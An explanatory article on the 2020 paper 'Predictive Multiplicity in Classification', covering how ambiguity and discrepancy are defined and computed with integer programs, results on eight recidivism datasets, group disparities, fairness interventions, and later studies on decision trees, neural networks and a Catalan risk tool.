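# "Predictive Multiplicity in Classification" by Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020)

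## What predictive multiplicity is and how it is measured

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020) is a machine learning paper by Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun about a weakness in the usual way of building models that sort people into two groups, such as defendants who will probably be arrested again and those who probably will not. Several such models can have almost the same error rate and still give the same person opposite predictions, which the authors call predictive multiplicity. They define two measures of how often this happens, show how to compute both exactly for a simple family of models, and apply them to data on recidivism, meaning a return to crime after an arrest or a sentence. On one dataset, 44% of predictions depended on which of the near-equal models was chosen, and switching to a single alternative could reverse 17% of predictions.

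The first version (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) dates from September 2019, when Marx was a senior at Haverford College and Calmon and Ustun were at Harvard. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues, published the final version in 2020.

### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to a case based on a list of numbers called features, such as a defendant's age and number of earlier arrests. Marx, Calmon and Ustun work with two labels, +1 and −1, and their computations use linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and returns +1 when the total is positive. With only two features, each case can be drawn as a point and the classifier as a straight line, with +1 on one side and −1 on the other.

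Developers choose the weights using past cases with known outcomes. The share of these cases that the classifier gets wrong is its training error. A low training error can be misleading, because a classifier that fits one sample very closely may also fit patterns that arose in it by chance. Developers therefore set some cases aside during fitting and test the classifier on them afterwards. The share it gets wrong, called the test error, estimates how it will do on new people.

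Practitioners usually use the model with the lowest error, but other models may have the same error or one that is only slightly higher.

### From conflicting explanations to conflicting predictions

Statisticians had noticed this long before 2019. Breiman (2001) gave the phenomenon its lasting name, the Rashomon effect, in the essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. He named it after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four people witness the same incident and tell the court very different stories about it.

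Breiman's simplest example is a linear regression, a formula that predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of variables. Suppose there are 30 variables and a statistician wants the best formula that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and in general many of the resulting formulas fit the data to within 1% of the best. Breiman writes out three such formulas. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, and its weight is −0.6 in one formula and −13.2 in another. Two researchers who each found a different one of these formulas would publish different lists of the variables that matter, and they could not tell from the fit to the data which list was right. Neural networks behave in the same way. Breiman trained a small one 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

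He worried about explanation, and about scientists who inferred causes from a model that happened to fit. Marx, Calmon and Ustun start from the fact that many models are now built only to predict, and that their predictions are used to make decisions about people. When models perform almost equally well, it matters more to defendants whether the models make different predictions in their case than whether they give different weight to age.

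Models can disagree about which variables matter without disagreeing much in their predictions. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) gives the example of two variables with a correlation of about 0.99. One model can use only the first variable and another only the second, yet their predictions may be nearly the same for everyone. Marx and colleagues illustrate the same point for classifiers with two lines at different angles that classify every data point the same way and differ only in regions with no data. This is a Rashomon effect without predictive multiplicity, which by their definition requires at least one person in the data whose predicted label changes under a nearly equally good model. The definition makes it possible to test the assumption that good models are good because they all predict much the same thing.

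### Ambiguity and discrepancy

The definitions start from a baseline model, h₀, which is the model one would deploy. In the paper, it is the linear classifier with the fewest training errors. The baseline should be the best model available because conflicts with a poor one might only reflect its poor quality. If the baseline is optimal, a developer can remove the conflicts only by changing the problem, through different data, another class of models or extra requirements.

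Let R(h) be the training error of a model h, as a share of the n people in the data, and let H be the class of models under consideration. Fix an error tolerance ε. The competing models are those whose error exceeds the baseline's by no more than ε:

S(ε) = { h in H : R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε }

Marx and his co-authors call S(ε) the ε-level set. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, list half a dozen names for the same object and choose "Rashomon set". *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) still uses the inequality that defines the set, but with test error instead of training error and any satisfactory model as the baseline.

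Predictive multiplicity exists as soon as one model in S(ε) reverses the baseline's prediction for one person. To say how much of it there is, the paper offers two numbers. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one competing model reverses:

α(ε) = (1/n) × the number of people i for whom some h in S(ε) has h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)

where xᵢ stands for the features of person i. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that a switch to any single competing model would reverse:

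δ(ε) = the maximum, over all h in S(ε), of (1/n) × the number of people i with h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)

A defendant has reason to care about ambiguity because it counts everyone who would have received the other label from at least one equally defensible model. Discrepancy matters more to a developer who is about to replace one model with another and wants to know how many decisions the switch could change.

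With only two possible labels, if two competing models assign a person different labels, one of them must differ from the baseline. Ambiguity is therefore the share of people to whom the models in the Rashomon set do not all assign the same label, and it stays the same if another model in that set becomes the baseline. Discrepancy may change, because it measures distance from the particular model used as the baseline.

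Discrepancy can never exceed ambiguity: δ(ε) ≤ α(ε). Discrepancy is the share of predictions reversed by the competing model that reverses the most. Ambiguity includes all of these predictions and adds any that only other competing models reverse. The two are equal when a single model reverses every prediction that any competing model would. Ambiguity can be much larger than discrepancy when each competing model differs from the baseline on only a few people, but on a different few each time. Marx and colleagues call this case unintuitive. It could also mislead a developer who compared each alternative with the baseline, because every comparison would show close agreement even though the predictions for a large part of the population depended on the choice of model.

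Ambiguity and discrepancy cover only one class of models and one fixed dataset. Ganesh and colleagues object that this leaves out many of the decisions developers make, such as which data to collect and how to clean them. The objection is sound, but as long as the baseline stays the same, adding models to the set can create conflicts and cannot remove any. Both measures are therefore lower bounds on the arbitrariness that exists once those decisions are included. The restriction to two labels has mattered less, since *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) and Hsu and Calmon (2022) supplied measures for models that output probabilities.

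### Why the tolerance should exceed zero

Marx and colleagues argue against setting ε to zero, which would admit only models that tie exactly for the lowest training error. A developer can reasonably expect the model with the lowest training error to do about as well in use as it did in training, but has much less reason to expect it to be the best model in use. A competitor with slightly more training errors may do better on new cases, so excluding it over a handful of mistakes would be hard to defend.

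Marx, Calmon and Ustun therefore say that ε should be large enough that the set will, with high probability, contain the model that performs best in deployment. They suggest setting ε using either a generalisation bound, a theorem that limits how far training error can stray from error on the whole population, or a confidence interval for the error on new cases. A developer can get this interval by refitting the model on many resampled versions of the data (the bootstrap) or by repeatedly fitting on one part of the data and testing on the rest (cross-validation). Their headline results use an ε of 1%, which they describe as a conservative default.

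Parikh's theoretical argument is that for a class of models with VC dimension d (roughly, how many points the class can label in every possible way), the gap between training error and population error is on the order of √(d/n), where n is the number of cases. We cannot distinguish models whose errors differ by less than this using the data at hand, and halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

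There is some evidence that this concern matters in practice. In data on COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, Marx and colleagues found that the model with the lowest test error entered the set only once ε reached 1%. This observation is weak evidence alone, because a test set is also a finite sample and ranking first on it is partly luck. But *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports the same difficulty for neural networks that classify medical images. Only two of the trained models differed significantly from each other at the 95% level. Among the near-equal models, those that did well on the data used to choose a model often did worse on the test data, and vice versa.

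A larger ε admits models that really are worse. Neither measure can fall as ε increases, so a value for either means little without the ε used to compute it.

### A hundred points and four lines

Exact ties do occur, and the paper has a small example in which they are as damaging as they can be. It places 100 points at the four corners of a square, 25 at each. The points at (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the label +1, and those at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the label −1. (The first version has 400 points in the same proportions.)

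No straight line can separate these labels. A linear classifier computes a score b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and returns +1 when it is positive. To be right at (0, 1) and (1, 0) it needs two positive scores, and these add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂. The scores at (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to exactly the same quantity, so at least one of them must be positive too, and the classifier gets that corner wrong. The lowest possible error is therefore one corner, or 25%. There are four ways to miss one corner, and a line exists for each:

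| Corner (x₁, x₂) | True label of its 25 points | h₀ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | − | − | − | − | + |
| (0, 1) | + | + | − | + | + |
| (1, 0) | + | + | + | − | + |
| (1, 1) | − | + | − | − | − |
| Corner it gets wrong | | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Training error | | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Any of the four classifiers could serve as the baseline. If it is h₀, each alternative corrects h₀'s error at the corner (1, 1), is wrong at one corner where h₀ is right, and agrees with h₀ at the other two. Switching to any alternative reverses 50 predictions, so the discrepancy at ε = 0 is 50%. The other corner where predictions change is (0, 1) for h₁, (1, 0) for h₂ and (0, 0) for h₃. At least one alternative therefore reverses the prediction for every point in the data, and the ambiguity is 100%.

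More data of the same kind would not help choose among the four classifiers either. Marx and colleagues assume that the sample perfectly mirrors the population, so all four also have a test error of 25%. The multiplicity arises here because the classifiers are restricted to straight lines. Parikh distinguishes multiplicity that shrinks as the sample grows from multiplicity with other sources, such as a deliberate restriction to a class too simple for the problem. The square is a clear example of the second kind, since a small decision tree that splits first on x₁ and then on x₂ would label all 100 points correctly.

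### A ceiling on discrepancy

How different can a competing model be from the baseline? The paper proves a limit. If R is the baseline's error rate, then

δ(ε) ≤ 2R + ε

The published argument uses the triangle inequality. The distance between two lists of predictions is at most the sum of their distances from the true labels. Counting gives the same result. With two labels, whenever a competing model reverses a prediction, it either corrects a mistake of the baseline or makes a new one. Let c be the share of people whose predictions it corrects and k the share for whom it creates an error. If the baseline's error rate is R, the competing model's is R − c + k. Since the competing model belongs to the set, its error rate is at most R + ε, so k ≤ c + ε. The total share of reversals, c + k, is therefore at most 2c + ε. A model cannot correct more mistakes than the baseline made, so c ≤ R, and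 the total is at most 2R + ε.

When the baseline is optimal, k cannot be smaller than c either, or the competitor would make fewer errors than the baseline. At ε = 0, k and c are equal, so switching between tied models newly misclassifies one person for each person it newly classifies correctly.

The square meets the bound exactly. R is 25% and ε is zero, so the bound is 50%, and each alternative reaches it by correcting all 25 of the baseline's errors and making 25 others. On real data, the discrepancy can be well below the bound. On the COMPAS data for rearrest, the baseline's training error is 32.7%, so at a tolerance of 1% the bound is 66.4%, about four times the discrepancy that Marx and colleagues measured. The bound is most informative for accurate models, and they describe this as accuracy "pinching" multiplicity. With a baseline error of 2% and a tolerance of 1%, no competing model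 can reverse more than 5% of predictions.

The bound limits the share of predictions that any single competing model can reverse. It does not limit ambiguity, which is the share of predictions that at least one competing model reverses. In the square example, the bound is 50% and ambiguity is 100%. The gap can be larger. Suppose that a class contains no perfect model for 100 people but does contain, for each person, a model that errs only on that person. The baseline then has an error rate of 1%, and at ε = 0 switching to a competing model reverses at most two predictions. But ambiguity is 100%, because each person the baseline classifies correctly is misclassified by some competing model, and every competing model corrects the baseline's one error.

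## Computing the two measures with integer programs

Ambiguity and discrepancy both depend on the whole Rashomon set, which is usually far too large to list. A linear classifier's weights can take infinitely many values, but many choices of weights give everyone in the data the same predictions, so the number of distinct models is finite, though it can still be enormous. In their 2019 version, Marx and colleagues bound this number by counting the ways to choose which people a model misclassifies. For 100 people and 25 errors, there are about 2.4 × 10²³ ways. The bound is loose because straight lines can produce only some of these patterns (four in the square example), but with thousands of people and about twenty features, too many remain to list. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) also describes listing the set as generally intractable,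 and instead searches it for models with particular properties.

Marx and colleagues also use search, because neither measure requires a list of all the competing models. To compute discrepancy, they need to find only the one that disagrees most with the baseline model, and for ambiguity they check for each person whether any competing model changes their prediction.

### Why the programs count errors directly

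Most training software minimises a smooth substitute for the number of errors, because the number itself gives an algorithm no slope to follow. A small change in the weights usually leaves the number unchanged, and a slightly larger change makes it jump. A common substitute is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y × score)), which falls gradually as a person's score moves towards the correct side of the line.

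The substitute is fast to minimise, but it weighs errors unequally. Someone far on the wrong side of the line adds much more to the logistic loss than someone barely on the wrong side, although each counts as one error. Some models with very few errors therefore have a poor logistic loss, and vice versa. Since error rates determine which models belong to the Rashomon set, Marx and colleagues warn that searching only models with a near-optimal substitute loss could overestimate or underestimate multiplicity.

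Marx, Calmon and Ustun use mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the program that finds the baseline, each person has a variable that is 1 if the classifier gets that person wrong and 0 otherwise, so the sum of these variables is the exact number of errors. Solvers such as CPLEX, Gurobi and CBC solve these programs by branch-and-bound. The solver fixes some of the variables, works out the best result this partial choice allows, and discards the choice if that result cannot beat the best model found so far.

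A solver that minimises errors returns a classifier, the number of errors it makes, and a lower bound on the number of errors any classifier can make. The returned classifier's error count is an upper bound on the minimum. If it makes 300 errors and the lower bound is 290, the minimum is between 290 and 300. When the two bounds are equal, the solver has certified the classifier as optimal. The baseline classifier for the COMPAS rearrest data is certified in this way.

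### The discrepancy program

To find the competing model that disagrees most with the baseline, the program minimises agreement. Each person i has an indicator aᵢ, which should be 1 if the new classifier agrees with the baseline about that person and 0 if it reverses the prediction. The program minimises the sum of the indicators, and a constraint for each person connects aᵢ to the weights:

M × aᵢ ≥ γ + h₀(xᵢ) × sᵢ

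Here sᵢ is the new classifier's score for person i, γ is a small margin such as 0.0001, and M is a constant. If the two classifiers agree, h₀(xᵢ) and sᵢ have the same sign, so the right-hand side is positive and aᵢ must be 1. The indicator aᵢ can be 0 only if sᵢ has the opposite sign from the baseline's prediction and is at least γ away from zero. M must be at least as large as the right-hand side can become, so that the constraint rules nothing out when aᵢ is 1, which is why it is called a "Big-M" constraint.

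The program also requires the absolute values of the weights, including the constant, to add up to 1. Doubling every weight doubles every score without changing any prediction, so without a fixed scale the margin would be meaningless and no M would be large enough. With the scale fixed, no score can be larger in absolute value than the largest feature value, so M can be that value plus γ. Marx, Calmon and Ustun converted every feature in the recidivism data to 0 or 1, so an M of 1.0001 is enough.

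One more constraint keeps the new classifier within the error tolerance:

(1/n) × the sum over all i of yᵢ × h₀(xᵢ) × (1 − aᵢ) ≤ ε

The factor 1 − aᵢ is 1 for people whose prediction changes and 0 for everyone else. The product yᵢ × h₀(xᵢ) is +1 where the baseline was right and −1 where it was wrong. Each reversal that creates an error therefore adds one to the sum, and each that corrects an error subtracts one. Suppose a classifier corrects 80 of the baseline's errors among 1,000 people and makes 90 new ones. It reverses 170 predictions but has only 10 more errors than the baseline, so it just qualifies at a tolerance of 1%.

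The constraints printed in the 2020 version force aᵢ to 1 for every agreement but do not force it to 0 for every reversal. Minimising the sum usually sets it to 0 anyway, but a solver may set aᵢ to 1 for a reversal that creates an error. That error is then left out of the tolerance count, so the program can accept a classifier with too many errors. The 2019 version has a second set of Big-M constraints that forces aᵢ to 0 for reversals, and a correct implementation needs both sets. The model behind the headline 17% discrepancy on COMPAS still belongs to the Rashomon set at 1%, since its training error is 33.6%, against 32.7% for the baseline.

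### The ambiguity program

For ambiguity, Marx and colleagues take one person at a time and look for the most accurate linear classifier that reverses the baseline's prediction for that person. They call it a pathological classifier, gᵢ. The program is the one that finds the baseline, with an added constraint that puts person i's score on the opposite side of the line by at least γ:

γ ≤ −h₀(xᵢ) × sᵢ

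At least one competing model reverses the prediction exactly when the error of gᵢ is within ε of the baseline's, because no classifier that reverses the prediction makes fewer errors than gᵢ. Ambiguity is the share of people whose gᵢ falls within this tolerance. Here the indicators record errors, and the constraints only need to force an indicator on when an error occurs, because recording an error that did not happen would only increase the total being minimized.

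People with identical features always receive the same prediction, so the 2019 version solves one program for each distinct combination of features. The square example would need four programs for its 100 points.

### Covering every tolerance

The ambiguity programs do not contain ε. The gap between the errors of gᵢ and the baseline is the smallest ε at which person i's prediction becomes ambiguous. Once the solver has found this gap for everyone, the ambiguity at any ε is the share of people whose gap is at most ε.

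Earlier solutions also make later programs faster. Each pathological classifier goes into a pool, and the solver starts the next program from the most accurate classifier in the pool that already reverses the next person's prediction. This classifier gives the solver an upper bound. A certified baseline gives a lower bound, since no classifier can make fewer errors. When two people have identical features and opposite outcomes, any classifier must be wrong about exactly one of them, and adding this constraint raises the lower bound.

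Computing discrepancy requires a separate program for each tolerance ε. The authors solve these programs in increasing order of ε and start each from the previous solution. Since discrepancy cannot fall as ε increases, each value is a lower bound on the next. According to the 2019 version, this is many times faster than solving each program from scratch. A developer can then plot both measures against ε to see whether a small change in the tolerance would change them much.

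### What an unfinished run proves

For each dataset, Marx and colleagues allowed six hours for the baseline, six for all the discrepancy programs together and six for all the ambiguity programs together, on a 3.33 GHz processor with 16 GB of memory. The COMPAS rearrest data have 5,380 records. If each record needed its own ambiguity program, there would be only about four seconds per program, so the shortcuts are important.

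A solver run that stops early still gives valid bounds on both measures. Suppose the solver has found a competing model that agrees with the baseline on 850 of 1,000 people, and has proved that none agrees on fewer than 800. The discrepancy is then between 15% and 20%. For ambiguity, a person counts if the solver has found a classifier within the tolerance that reverses their prediction, and does not count if the lower bound on such a classifier's errors is above the tolerance. Counting none of the remaining people, whose status is unresolved, gives a lower bound on ambiguity, and counting all of them gives an upper bound.

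The method does not always finish in reasonable time, and its bounds are of little use if they stay far apart. Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, ran the published code on their own version of the COMPAS data, with 5,287 people and seven features, and had no results after several hours. They report that the exact programs are especially slow when features are continuous. The original experiments may have been manageable partly because every feature was converted to 0 or 1.

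Ali and colleagues went back to the logistic loss to save time, but still forced a reversal for each person in turn. They then discarded every classifier whose actual accuracy fell outside the tolerance. On an artificial dataset of 10,000 points with two features, their method flagged 36% of points as ambiguous at a tolerance of 5%, compared with 38% for the exact ambiguity programs, and their substitutes were up to 10,000 times faster. On COMPAS at a tolerance of 1%, the method flagged half of the people. A search modelled on the discrepancy program trained 1,000 classifiers with varying degrees of disagreement and flagged only 12%.

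### A pool of ordinary models

Many developers will have neither an integer programming solver nor the time to use one. Marx and colleagues therefore tried an ad hoc pool, a collection of models trained by ordinary methods with varied settings. They fitted 1,100 logistic regressions to the COMPAS rearrest data with penalties that discourage large weights. The 2019 version lists 11 mixtures of two kinds of penalty, each at 100 strengths. The baseline was the model with the lowest error in five-fold cross-validation.

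At a tolerance of 1%, the pool had an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, while the integer programs found 44% and 17%. The pool's figures were so much lower because it contained only models that penalised logistic regression can produce, and all 1,100 were fitted to the same data. Models with similar penalties tend to be nearly identical. The pool underestimated ambiguity more than discrepancy, probably because ambiguity can depend on many different models and the pool was not built to find models that change particular people's predictions.

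In the 2019 version, Marx, Calmon and Ustun also attribute the pool's inaccurate estimates to a suboptimal baseline. A baseline with more errors than necessary gives different predictions and raises the error that a competing model may have, so a pool can in principle overestimate the measures as well as underestimate them. They conclude that a pool can detect predictive multiplicity but cannot certify that there is none.

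### A pool that came much closer

Ad hoc pools did better in a more recent test. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) want providers of high-risk systems to check for conflicting predictions. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, they compared a pool with a complete list of the models in the Rashomon set. An algorithm called TreeFarms can produce such a list for small decision trees on data with only yes-or-no features. On COMPAS, it found over two million trees, which together had an ambiguity of 0.52. A pool of only 500 trees reached 0.48.

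| | Linear classifiers (2020) | Decision trees (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity, exact method | 44% | 52% |
| Ambiguity, ad hoc pool | 10% | 48% |
| Share of exact ambiguity found by the pool | 23% | 92% |
| Tolerance | 1 point of error | 5 points of accuracy after a penalty for size |
| What varied within the pool | Penalties | Tree depth, splitting rule, random seed and training sample |
| Baseline for the pool | Best by cross-validation | Best tree from the full list |

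The two comparisons were made under different conditions. The tree experiment used a tolerance of 0.05, applied to accuracy minus 0.01 for each leaf, or end point, of the tree. The best tree had three leaves and an accuracy of 65.4%, so another tree with three leaves qualified with an accuracy of 60.4%, while a tree with eight leaves needed 65.4%. For trees of the same size, this tolerance is five times the one used in 2020, and allowing less accurate models makes it easier for ordinary training to find conflicting ones. The pool's baseline also came from the full list, which a developer who needs a pool would not have. The experiments also used different versions of the COMPAS data.

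How Frohnapfel and colleagues built their pool probably matters too. They trained each tree on a random sample one-fifth the size of the training data, whereas every model in the 2020 pool was trained on the same data. In an artificial problem where half of the points were toss-ups, they found that 10,000 trees trained on identical data badly underestimated the conflict, while 200 trees trained on resampled data came close to the true amount. Resampling also found more conflict in nearly all of their tests on real data, some of which used logistic regression. A developer who relies on a pool should therefore vary the training data as well as the settings. Even then, all the models in the pool may agree about a person while a model outside it disagrees.

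### Neural networks

The integer programs above apply only to linear classifiers, and for neural networks there is no complete list of models to check a pool against. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks and varied one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They used three datasets with numerical features and two image datasets, with tolerances from 0.1% to 3%.

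On the numerical data, different starting weights usually produced the most conflict, even though fewer of the resulting networks were accurate enough to qualify. Changing the data order or dropout gave larger sets of networks with near-equal accuracy, and these networks agreed more often. A developer therefore cannot judge how much predictions conflict by counting the good models a training procedure produces. Adding models to a set can never lower its ambiguity, but that rule does not apply to this comparison because the sets came from different pools and one did not contain the other.

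On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, ambiguity reached about 50%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it was typically below 20%. Apicella and colleagues caution that their pools contain only networks that these training procedures can produce, and that 100 networks may be too few in other settings. They also found that ambiguity on CIFAR-10 levelled off at moderate tolerances, and infer that a fairly small group of networks accounts for most of the disagreement. The levelling off could also come from the pool's size, since ambiguity cannot rise further once all 100 networks qualify.

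## How many predictions conflict in recidivism data

Marx and colleagues ran their integer programs on eight prediction problems, all about people in the American criminal justice system. They chose recidivism because conflicting predictions about it have ethical consequences, and because multiplicity might be an overlooked objection to recidivism prediction, in addition to those critics already raise.

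### Eight prediction problems

The data come from three sources. ProPublica, an American news organisation, published the COMPAS records with its 2016 investigation of the score. Two pretrial problems, both for California, use federal statistics on felony defendants in large urban counties. The other four problems use a Justice Department study of prisoners released in 1994, and cover California and New York.

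| Source | Outcome to predict | Records | Features | Baseline training error | Baseline test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Rearrest for any crime | 5,380 | 18 | 32.7% | 33.4% |
| COMPAS | Rearrest for a violent crime | 8,768 | 18 | 37.7% | 37.9% |
| Pretrial, California | Rearrest | 9,926 | 22 | 34.1% | 34.4% |
| Pretrial, California | Failure to appear in court | 8,738 | 22 | 36.3% | 36.3% |
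| Released prisoners, California | Rearrest for any offence | 114,522 | 20 | 34.4% | 34.2% |
| Released prisoners, California | Rearrest for a drug offence | 96,664 | 20 | 36.3% | 36.2% |
| Released prisoners, New York | Rearrest for any offence | 31,624 | 20 | 31.0% | 31.8% |
| Released prisoners, New York | Rearrest for a drug offence | 27,526 | 20 | 32.5% | 33.6% |

(The 2019 version lists failure to appear as the outcome for both pretrial problems, but the name of one dataset, pretrial_CA_arrest, points to arrest.)

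Marx, Calmon and Ustun dropped records with missing entries, fitted the models to 80% of each dataset and kept the other 20% for testing. When few people are rearrested, a classifier can make few errors by predicting "no rearrest" for everyone, which is useless. The researchers therefore oversampled, repeating records with the rarer outcome until both outcomes were equally common. Oversampling counts some people more than once, but they found that it changed their measures of multiplicity by less than 1%.

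Training and test errors differ by at most 1.1 percentage points, so the baseline models did not simply memorise their training data. But they are not very accurate: they are wrong 31% to 38% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss when outcomes are balanced. Competing models could correct many of these errors, so the upper limit on discrepancy at a tolerance of 1% is between 63% and 76%.

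### From 4% to 53%

At that tolerance, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight problems. For any rearrest in the COMPAS data, ambiguity was 44%, or 2,355 people, and discrepancy was 17%. Since no single competing model reverses more than 17% of predictions, it takes at least three to reverse all the ambiguous ones. For violent rearrest, discrepancy was also 17%, but ambiguity was 53%, so more than half of the people had a prediction that at least one competing model would reverse.

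The width of the range matters as much as its upper end, because a developer cannot tell from the error rate alone how many predictions conflict. All eight baseline models have similar error rates, but the share of predictions that conflict across the Rashomon set ranges from almost none in one problem to most in another.

### Three models and one defendant

Marx and colleagues show three of their classifiers for predicting rearrest in the COMPAS data, with each one's prediction for the same defendant. The integer programs fix the scale of the weights, so they can be compared across the classifiers.

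| | Baseline model | Most accurate model that reverses this defendant's prediction | Competing model that reverses the most predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for this defendant | Rearrest | No rearrest | No rearrest |
| Training error | 32.7% | 32.7% | 33.6% |
| Test error | 33.4% | 33.4% | 34.5% |
| Training predictions reversed | – | Very few | 16.8% |
| Test predictions reversed | – | 0.0% | 15.1% |
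| Weight for age 25 or under | +0.5 | +10.3 | +7.7 |
| Weight for age 46 or over | −16.4 | −9.9 | −7.8 |
| Weight for being female | −16.3 | −9.7 | −7.6 |
| Weight for a misdemeanour charge | −0.2 | −0.2 | −7.5 |

The middle model gives youth about 20 times as much weight as the baseline does, but the two models make the same prediction for almost everyone. This defendant is one of the few exceptions. The paper reports that the models disagree on 0.0037% of the training records, which must be an error, since one record in 5,380 is already 0.02%. If the paper printed a fraction as a percentage, the true figure is 0.37%, or about 20 records.

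The model on the right has 0.9 points more training error than the baseline and reverses 16.8% of its predictions. The shares of new errors and corrections add up to 16.8% and differ by 0.9 points, so about 8.9% of predictions become wrong and about 8.0% become right. Among 5,380 records, that is roughly 428 corrections, or about a quarter of the baseline's mistakes, and 476 new errors, which affect other people.

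It is hard to tell from the test data whether the baseline is really better than its competitor. The test set is one-fifth of the records, or about 1,076, and the models disagree on about 162 of them. The baseline is right on roughly 87 of these and the competitor on 75. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three. A developer who chooses the baseline for its lower test error is therefore deciding 162 cases on very weak evidence.

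### Whose predictions are ambiguous

The burden did not fall evenly. In the data on violent rearrest, Marx and colleagues broke down ambiguity at the 1% tolerance by ethnic group:

| Group | Records | Ambiguous predictions |
|---|---|---|
| African-American | 4,042 | 72.9% |
| Caucasian | 3,923 | 37.2% |
| Hispanic | 579 | 32.5% |
| Other | 224 | 34.4% |

African-Americans account for 46% of the records and 63% of the ambiguous predictions. The choice of model can change the prediction for nearly three-quarters of African-Americans, but for little more than a third of the next largest group. This does not show that the baseline treats African-Americans more harshly, because an ambiguous prediction may be a favourable one that a competing model would reverse. The paper does not explain the gap between the groups. One possibility is that more African-American defendants have scores close to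 the decision threshold, where a small change in the weights is enough to change the prediction.

Such a gap might also matter in law. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), which deals with hiring, argues that greater arbitrariness for a protected group can itself count as an adverse impact, the term in American employment law for a practice that disadvantages such a group. On that view, an employer could have a legal problem even if its model selected every group at the same rate.

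### Fairness as a tie-breaker

One way to choose among competing models is to pick the one that does best on a second goal, such as equal treatment of groups. Marx, Calmon and Ustun support this when the second goal is justified, but it may not single out one model. For the COMPAS rearrest data, they found 102 models within 1% of the baseline on both training error and the disparity between African-Americans and everyone else. Each model gave a different set of predictions.

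Fairness interventions, which alter a model or its training to narrow the gaps between groups, can make the conflict worse. For one experiment in *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained ten random forests (models that average many decision trees) to predict students' performance. The forests differed only in their random seed, which determines the random choices made in training, and they mostly agreed. After an intervention, predictions remained consistent for about half of the students, but for 20% they were comparable to a coin flip.

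On data from a Brazilian college entrance exam, interventions cut the average gap in error rates between racial groups from 0.28 to 0.04, and accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. These usual statistics would not have revealed that two of the three methods made scores vary much more for half of the candidates when the random seed changed. The third method produced models that agreed on 90% of cases, which Long and colleagues did not consider a concern.

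An extra fairness requirement can create more conflict, which seems odd because it ought to rule models out. "Predictive Multiplicity in Classification" explains this using a classifier with a single cut-off. Suppose the cut-off with the fewest errors has a fairness gap of 0.15, and the limit is 0.10. The developer has to move the cut-off, and in the paper's example there are two equally accurate places to put it, one on each side of the original. There are now two best models instead of one, and they disagree about everyone between the new cut-offs.

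This is compatible with the tie-break on COMPAS, where adding a fairness requirement to a fixed Rashomon set could only shrink it, and left 102 models. An intervention also changes the baseline, so if the best fair model has a higher error than the old baseline, the same tolerance admits models that did not qualify before.

Long and colleagues brought the variation back down to the level of the original forests by averaging the scores of 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on the student data. The fairness gaps stayed small. They worked with education and census data, so the size of the effect in recidivism prediction is unknown.

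### How far the percentages can be trusted

Both measures describe worst cases. Ambiguity counts a defendant if even one competing model reverses the prediction, however many others in the Rashomon set do the same. One equally accurate model may be enough for a defendant who wants to contest a label, but the 44% figure doesn't measure how much typical models disagree.

The set may also include models that nobody would defend. The printed baseline for COMPAS rearrest subtracts 32.6 points from the score of anyone with five or more juvenile misdemeanours, so a long juvenile record lowers the predicted risk. Presumably few people have such a record, so the weight hardly affects the number of errors. Nothing in the programs prevents this or similar oddities in the competing models.

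Marx, Calmon and Ustun computed the measures on training data, but they report similar values on the test sets. They considered only linear classifiers, and other kinds of model could add conflicts. They also gave the solver the same amount of time for 114,522 records as for 5,380, so the figures for the larger datasets may be bounds rather than certified exact values.

### A test in Catalan prisons

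Most of the eight problems use rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending, although an arrest is not a conviction and arrest rates often differ between groups. Ashwin Singh and Carlos Castillo make this objection in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a June 2026 study of RisCanvi, a tool that has supported decisions about prisoners in Catalonia since 2009. RisCanvi combines 43 features, such as age at first offence and level of education, into a risk score that prison staff and judges consider when they decide on parole or sentence conditions.

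Singh and Castillo worked with researchers at the Catalan Department of Justice to turn the legal definition of recidivism into an algorithm. It checks whether a released person committed a new crime within five years and went back to prison for it. They applied it to 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, and 39% of them ended in a return to prison. The 1,881 releases from 2019 served as test data.

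Their models are closely related to those in the 2020 paper. They used SLIM, a mixed-integer program by Ustun and Cynthia Rudin that builds linear classifiers with whole-number weights. Starting from ten SLIM models, they searched for others within 1% of the starting model's error whose error rates differed least between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. This gave a pool of 78 models.

Two models drawn at random from the pool gave the same prediction in 91% of test cases. Singh and Castillo derived a minimum for this agreement from error rates alone. If every model is wrong about 35% of the time, as SLIM is on the test data, the minimum for a pool of this size is about 54%, which occurs when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the cases. The real models agreed much more often because they tended to be wrong about the same people. Their weights still varied a great deal,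 much like those of the first two COMPAS models above.

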